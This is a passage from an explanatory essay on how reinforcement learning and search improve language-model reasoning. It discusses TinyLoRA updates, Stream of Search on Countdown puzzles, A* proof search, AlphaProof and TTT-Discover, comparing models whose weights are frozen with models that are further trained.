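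To get their best small updates, Zhu and colleagues first used RLVR to train a teacher with a much larger add-on. They then trained a student with 3,984 TinyLoRA numbers to match the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own attempts, and rounded each number to one of five values. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the small add-on gave training rewards about 10% lower and guarantees about 15% lower.

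So the small add-on could hold most of what the teacher had learned, but reinforcement learning found it more easily with more parameters to adjust. DeepSeek's distillation results showed a similar gap between what a network can store and what it can find through its own search. The student's success also counts against a simple version of the information argument, because the teacher's token probabilities trained a tiny update better than right-or-wrong verdicts did, despite carrying far more information. The student was learning from its own text in this experiment, which may matter more than the number of bits.

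### Does a 26-byte update mean the ability was already there?

Thirteen numbers can't contain the arithmetic and language needed for GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had this knowledge and that training only had to change its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Their comparison of model sizes supports this. Larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trained numbers to come within 5% of the performance of full training, as we would expect if they already had more knowledge.

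Short messages can have large effects on a language model. The opening "Let's solve this using Python." raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15 points without any training. It is 30 bytes long, about the size of the 13 trained numbers, and it didn't teach the model to program.

But the size of an update doesn't limit how much it changes a model's behavior. There are about 4 × 10⁶² possible settings of 208 bits, and the useful ones may be very rare. Each number also affects every token, and small improvements at each step multiply over a long solution. A short update could therefore make a model solve problems it had almost never solved before. To find out whether this one did, researchers would have to compare coverage before and after training, but Morris and colleagues report only accuracy. The number of parameters also doesn't determine how far the weights move, since each parameter can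 take a large or small value. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026), which uses TinyLoRA to adjust how high a robot carries objects, measures that distance separately.

The choice of model and test also favors a small update. GSM8K is easy for a modern model, and the contamination studies suggest, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge, that Qwen2.5's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well, and barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers. They don't report a run with random rewards, which would have shown how much of Qwen's gain depended on the verifier.

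For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, training most likely made an existing ability more reliable. The model already solved at least three quarters of the problems on the first attempt, so there was little left to discover. The evidence for this explanation is weaker for AIME problems and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where small updates recovered much less of the gain. The rest of the gain could come from new ability, or from a larger number of existing habits that each needed a separate adjustment.

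## What a model can still search for once its weights are frozen

R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts at problems during reinforcement learning, and each attempt was graded and compared with 15 others at the same problem. The frozen weights keep only the resulting changes to the probabilities of the model's outputs, not a record of the attempts, grades or comparisons.

| Part of the search | What it did during training | What the finished model has |
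|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | Lowered the odds of the tokens in them | Lower odds for similar steps, but no list of what failed |
| Verifier | Checked each final answer | At most a habit of checking its own work in writing |
| Comparison between attempts | Set the direction and size of each update | Nothing, unless somebody samples several attempts and compares them |

The trained model in the multiplication example may still sometimes write "17 × 4 = 58", and no program will stop it. The verifier could check answers during training only because the developers already knew the correct ones, which they rarely do for a new problem.

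### Finding a correct answer without recognizing it

A model can therefore write a correct solution and be unable to tell that it is correct. In eight attempts at 17 × 24, the base model gave the correct answer, 408, twice and 398 three times. A verifier would pick 408, but the usual substitute, taking the most common answer, would pick 398.

Asking the model to judge its own attempts may not help much either. Suppose 1% of its attempts are right, and it accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 9 of the 10 right ones and 198 of the 990 wrong ones, so only about 4% of the answers it accepts are right. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, lists unreliable self-verification among the failures that recur across different kinds of reasoning.

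Some problems are much easier to check than to solve, though. In Countdown, the number puzzle from the string-function experiments, the solver can check an attempt just by comparing its last result with the target. If a frozen model can search by itself on any problem, it should be able to on this one.

### Stream of Search

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested whether a language model can learn to search from written records of searches. Their puzzles had four input numbers and a target between 10 and 100. They wrote 12 simple search programs that differed in the order they explored options and in how they estimated which options were promising. The programs recorded their searches on 500,000 puzzles, including the wrong turns. Only 57% of the records ended in a solution.

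One of the paper's examples asks for 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. In shortened form, the search goes like this:

1. Try 74 − 44 = 30, which leaves 24, 36 and 30.
2. Try four other first moves, such as 44 − 36 = 8.
3. Return to 24, 36 and 30, and try 36 − 24 = 12, which leaves 30 and 12.
4. Try 24 other second moves, from this position and the other four.
5. Return to 30 and 12, and try 30 − 12 = 18. This is the target.

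The corresponding record of a clean solution has three lines of arithmetic and no mistakes: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18.

The researchers trained two 250-million-parameter networks from scratch, one on the search records and the other on clean solutions to all 500,000 puzzles. The second network therefore saw far more correct answers, but on puzzles with new input numbers it solved 25.73%, while the network trained on searches solved 51.27%.

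The clean-solution network has to choose a good first move before it has written anything, which requires look-ahead inside the network. The other network can write down a bad move, work out where it leads and go back. It has learned what the first section calls a stored procedure. The positions it visited overlapped only partly with those of any single one of the 12 programs, so it did not simply copy one of them. It also had to do the arithmetic itself, and made about two errors per search.

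The comparison favors the searching network in one respect, because it writes many more tokens per puzzle and can test many moves, while the clean-solution network writes only one solution. Sampling the clean-solution network repeatedly and checking each answer would be a fairer comparison. A written search can also be too long for these networks, which could handle 4,096 tokens of text. A search on a puzzle with five numbers can take 60,000.

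### What reinforcement learning added to the written search

Gandhi and colleagues then improved the searching network in two ways. Three rounds of fine-tuning on its own correct searches raised its accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and a reinforcement learning method that rewarded correct, short searches raised it by about 6. Both versions made fewer arithmetic errors and reached solutions sooner.

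The improved networks also solved about 36% of 10,000 training puzzles on which the original search had failed, although one of the other programs might have solved the same puzzles. On 10,000 puzzles that none of the 12 programs had solved, the networks solved about 4%. Reinforcement learning therefore helped them solve a few puzzles that the programs had not, but they had learned the search procedure and gained most of their accuracy through imitation.

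*Guided Stream of Search* (Moon, Park and Song, 2024), a follow-up, shows where such a network goes wrong. Its version of the network finished 73% of the puzzles when given the first of three correct operations, and 92% when given the first two. The network therefore failed on 8% of the puzzles even when only two numbers were left and a single operation would solve them.

The network assigns these assisted solutions low probability, so training on them directly may disrupt its other behavior. Moon and colleagues instead inserted each correct step into one of the network's own failed searches and had it continue from there. Fine-tuning on the results added 13 points of accuracy, and reinforcement learning brought the total gain to 20 points. When the network was fine-tuned only on searches it had generated without help, reinforcement learning gave no further benefit. As in Shi and colleagues'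 chemistry experiments, outside information helped the search find things worth reinforcing.

### Teaching a better search order

The 12 programs in Stream of Search were crude. Opedal and colleagues, whose reward experiments on logical proofs appeared earlier, used A\*, which chooses its next step by adding two numbers:

priority = steps needed so far + estimated steps still to go

A\* works on the conclusion with the lowest total. If the estimate is always zero, A\* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores in every direction equally. If the estimate is exact, the search goes almost directly to the goal. The training records listed the proof steps in the order A\* took them but omitted the priorities, so the language model had to infer which step should come next.

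On ProofWriter, a set of fairly small logic problems, this training followed by reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.2-3B's share of correct proofs from almost zero to 93.5% at best. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, reached 79.6% with only examples in its prompt. Because DeepSeek-V3.2 wasn't trained on the task, the result is better evidence of how well a small model can learn one procedure than of which model reasons better.

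On a second set of problems, with longer proofs and more dead ends, fine-tuning on searches with exact estimates gave poor accuracy. Fine-tuning on records from Dijkstra's algorithm gave the best accuracy on new problems, although the resulting searches were inefficient. This is probably the same effect as in Countdown. A record made with exact estimates shows good choices without the exploration that would justify them, so the model has to look ahead internally. The Dijkstra records include more of that exploration.

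It is less clear how systematically current reasoning models search in ordinary language. Opedal and colleagues cite evidence that these models often write much more than a problem needs, which researchers call overthinking. Length alone is a poor guide, since a careful search can be long and even a short answer can contain a wrong step. Their measure compares the number of steps a model takes with the number in the shortest proof, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 94.3% on it for ProofWriter. But the measure covers only correct proofs, so it leaves out searches that failed to reach one.

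We can calculate how many extra tries an unsystematic search needs in Countdown. With four numbers there are at most 24 first moves, 12 second moves and 4 third moves, or 1,152 sequences. If exactly one of them works, a search that never repeats a sequence needs about 577 tries on average, while one that picks at random and keeps no record of its tries needs 1,152. Without a record, the search also can't establish that a puzzle has no solution, because it can't confirm that every sequence has been tried. That may be part of why reasoning models confidently offered plans for the impossible problems in Kambhampati's tests.

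### Searching around a frozen model

A frozen model's results can still improve if something outside it does the searching. AlphaGo Zero gained over 2,000 rating points this way. For a language model, even a search over instructions can help. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (Sayana, Todi and Jash, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights stayed fixed. Gemini's accuracy on Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles, rose from 52.5% to 90.1%. The test had fewer than 50 items, but a gain that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

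So a frozen model may fail because of a bad prompt or a weak search rather than a missing ability. To learn what the weights lack, researchers can keep training the model on the problem it is failing and compare it with a frozen copy that gets the same chances to solve it. Two recent systems partly allow this comparison.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small trusted program checks every step, so it still has a verifier after training. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter network that suggests proof steps and estimates how many remain. A tree search modeled on AlphaZero's uses both outputs.

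The main training run covered about 80 million formal problems, which another model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. This training made the search far more efficient. The final network solves about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach 30% even with vastly more search.

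If AlphaProof still can't solve a problem, it resumes training. A generator writes many variants of the problem, such as simpler cases and generalizations, and the network trains on them with the same reinforcement learning method as before. Hubert and colleagues tested frozen and retrained versions on past IMO problems and on problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. Computing time is per problem, measured in hours or days on one of Google's TPU chips.

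| Weights | Computing time | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Frozen | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Updated | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Updated | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Five hundred days of further training added 14.6 points on the IMO problems and 16.7 on the Putnam problems compared with the longest search using frozen weights. The training also used a thousand times as much computing time as that search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights.

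Going from 2 minutes to 12 hours multiplies the computing time by 360 and adds 10.5 points on the IMO problems, or about 4.1 points for each tenfold increase. By rough extrapolation, the frozen search would reach about 56% after 500 days if it kept improving at that rate. The same calculation gives 53% for the Putnam problems. The updated versions would then be ahead by only 2 or 3 points.

The frozen search might well level off long before that. Hubert and colleagues say that further training often finds proofs that a larger tree search cannot. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof needed two to three days of further training for each of the three problems it solved, including the hardest of the competition, which only five human contestants solved. But their benchmark table includes no frozen search longer than 12 hours. The further training also had the variants to learn from, and a frozen search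 with access to proofs of the easier ones might do better too.

### Training on one problem to find one solution

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a matched comparison. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains a model on a single open problem, such as tightening a mathematical bound or making a program faster. Only the best solution found matters, so the weights are not needed afterward. RLVR normally keeps the weights and discards the attempts.

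The researchers trained a LoRA add-on for gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, using 50 updates with 512 attempts each. That comes to 25,600 attempts and about $500 per problem. A separate program scored each attempt, for example by measuring how fast the code ran.

The program stores earlier solutions and can give the model one to improve. It chooses the solution using a rule adapted from AlphaGo Zero's tree search, but rates each solution by the best result that has come from it rather than the average.

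The training objective also favors the best attempt over the average one. The method weights an attempt with reward R in proportion to e^{βR}, scales the weights so that they average 1, and subtracts 1 to get the advantage. (The full objective also includes a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is omitted here.) For three attempts with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and β = 2, the advantages are −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60. Subtracting the mean reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, would give −1, 0 and +1. The new rule therefore makes the middle attempt less likely, as well as the worst one.

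The most informative test used a competition to speed up a calculation from AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds. Yuksekgonul and colleagues switched parts of their method on and off, with the same number of attempts each time:

| Weights | Reuses earlier solutions? | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No | 5,352 |
| Updated, favoring the best attempts | No | 5,274 |
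| Frozen | Yes | 2,061 |
| Updated, ordinary average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| Updated, favoring the best attempts | Yes | 1,203 |

Reusing solutions made the frozen model's best program 2.6 times as fast. Updating the weights as well multiplied its speed by another 1.7, which took it past the best human entry. Without reuse, the updates achieved almost nothing, presumably because the model had to write a fast program from scratch on every attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning added little even with reuse.

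Each row gives the best program from a run, so luck may account for some of the differences. The versions had the same number of attempts but not the same total computation, because the updates also take computing time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also note that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

On the other problems, the frozen model sometimes did nearly as well as the model with further training. One was a problem about overlapping sets of numbers that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, where a smaller bound is better. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for searching with frozen models, had reached 0.380924. Plain sampling from the frozen gpt-oss-120b reached 0.380906, already a new record, and further training brought it to 0.380876. In a task about removing noise from genetic data, a frozen model that reused earlier solutions scored 0.70 and 0.71 on two datasets, compared with 0.71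 and 0.73 with training.

The method depends on a graded score. A program that runs 5% faster scores slightly higher than its predecessor, so the search can improve in small steps. On an unsolved problem, a right-or-wrong reward gives every failed attempt the same score, so the search can't tell which attempts came closer. AlphaProof gets around this by training on easier variants of the problem.

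### What the gain over a frozen copy measures

On the AlphaFold calculation, the frozen model with reuse ended with a program 858 microseconds slower than the trained model's. If both models had the same number of attempts and the same amount of computation, this gap would be a lower bound on what the frozen weights lacked, because a better training method could have found an even faster program. A researcher who trained only with the ordinary average reward would have measured a gap of 75 microseconds and might have concluded that the frozen weights lacked almost nothing.

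The bound also applies to only one way of using the frozen model. A better prompt or a better rule for choosing earlier solutions might reduce its time to, say, 1,500 microseconds, which would shrink the gap to about 300 microseconds. AlphaProof's gain of 15 to 17 points isn't a lower bound in this sense, because the frozen version had a thousandth of the computing time.

As with coverage, what a model can't do depends on how many attempts it gets, here 25,600. The trained model reached its fastest program through a series of updates, each based on programs the previous version had written.
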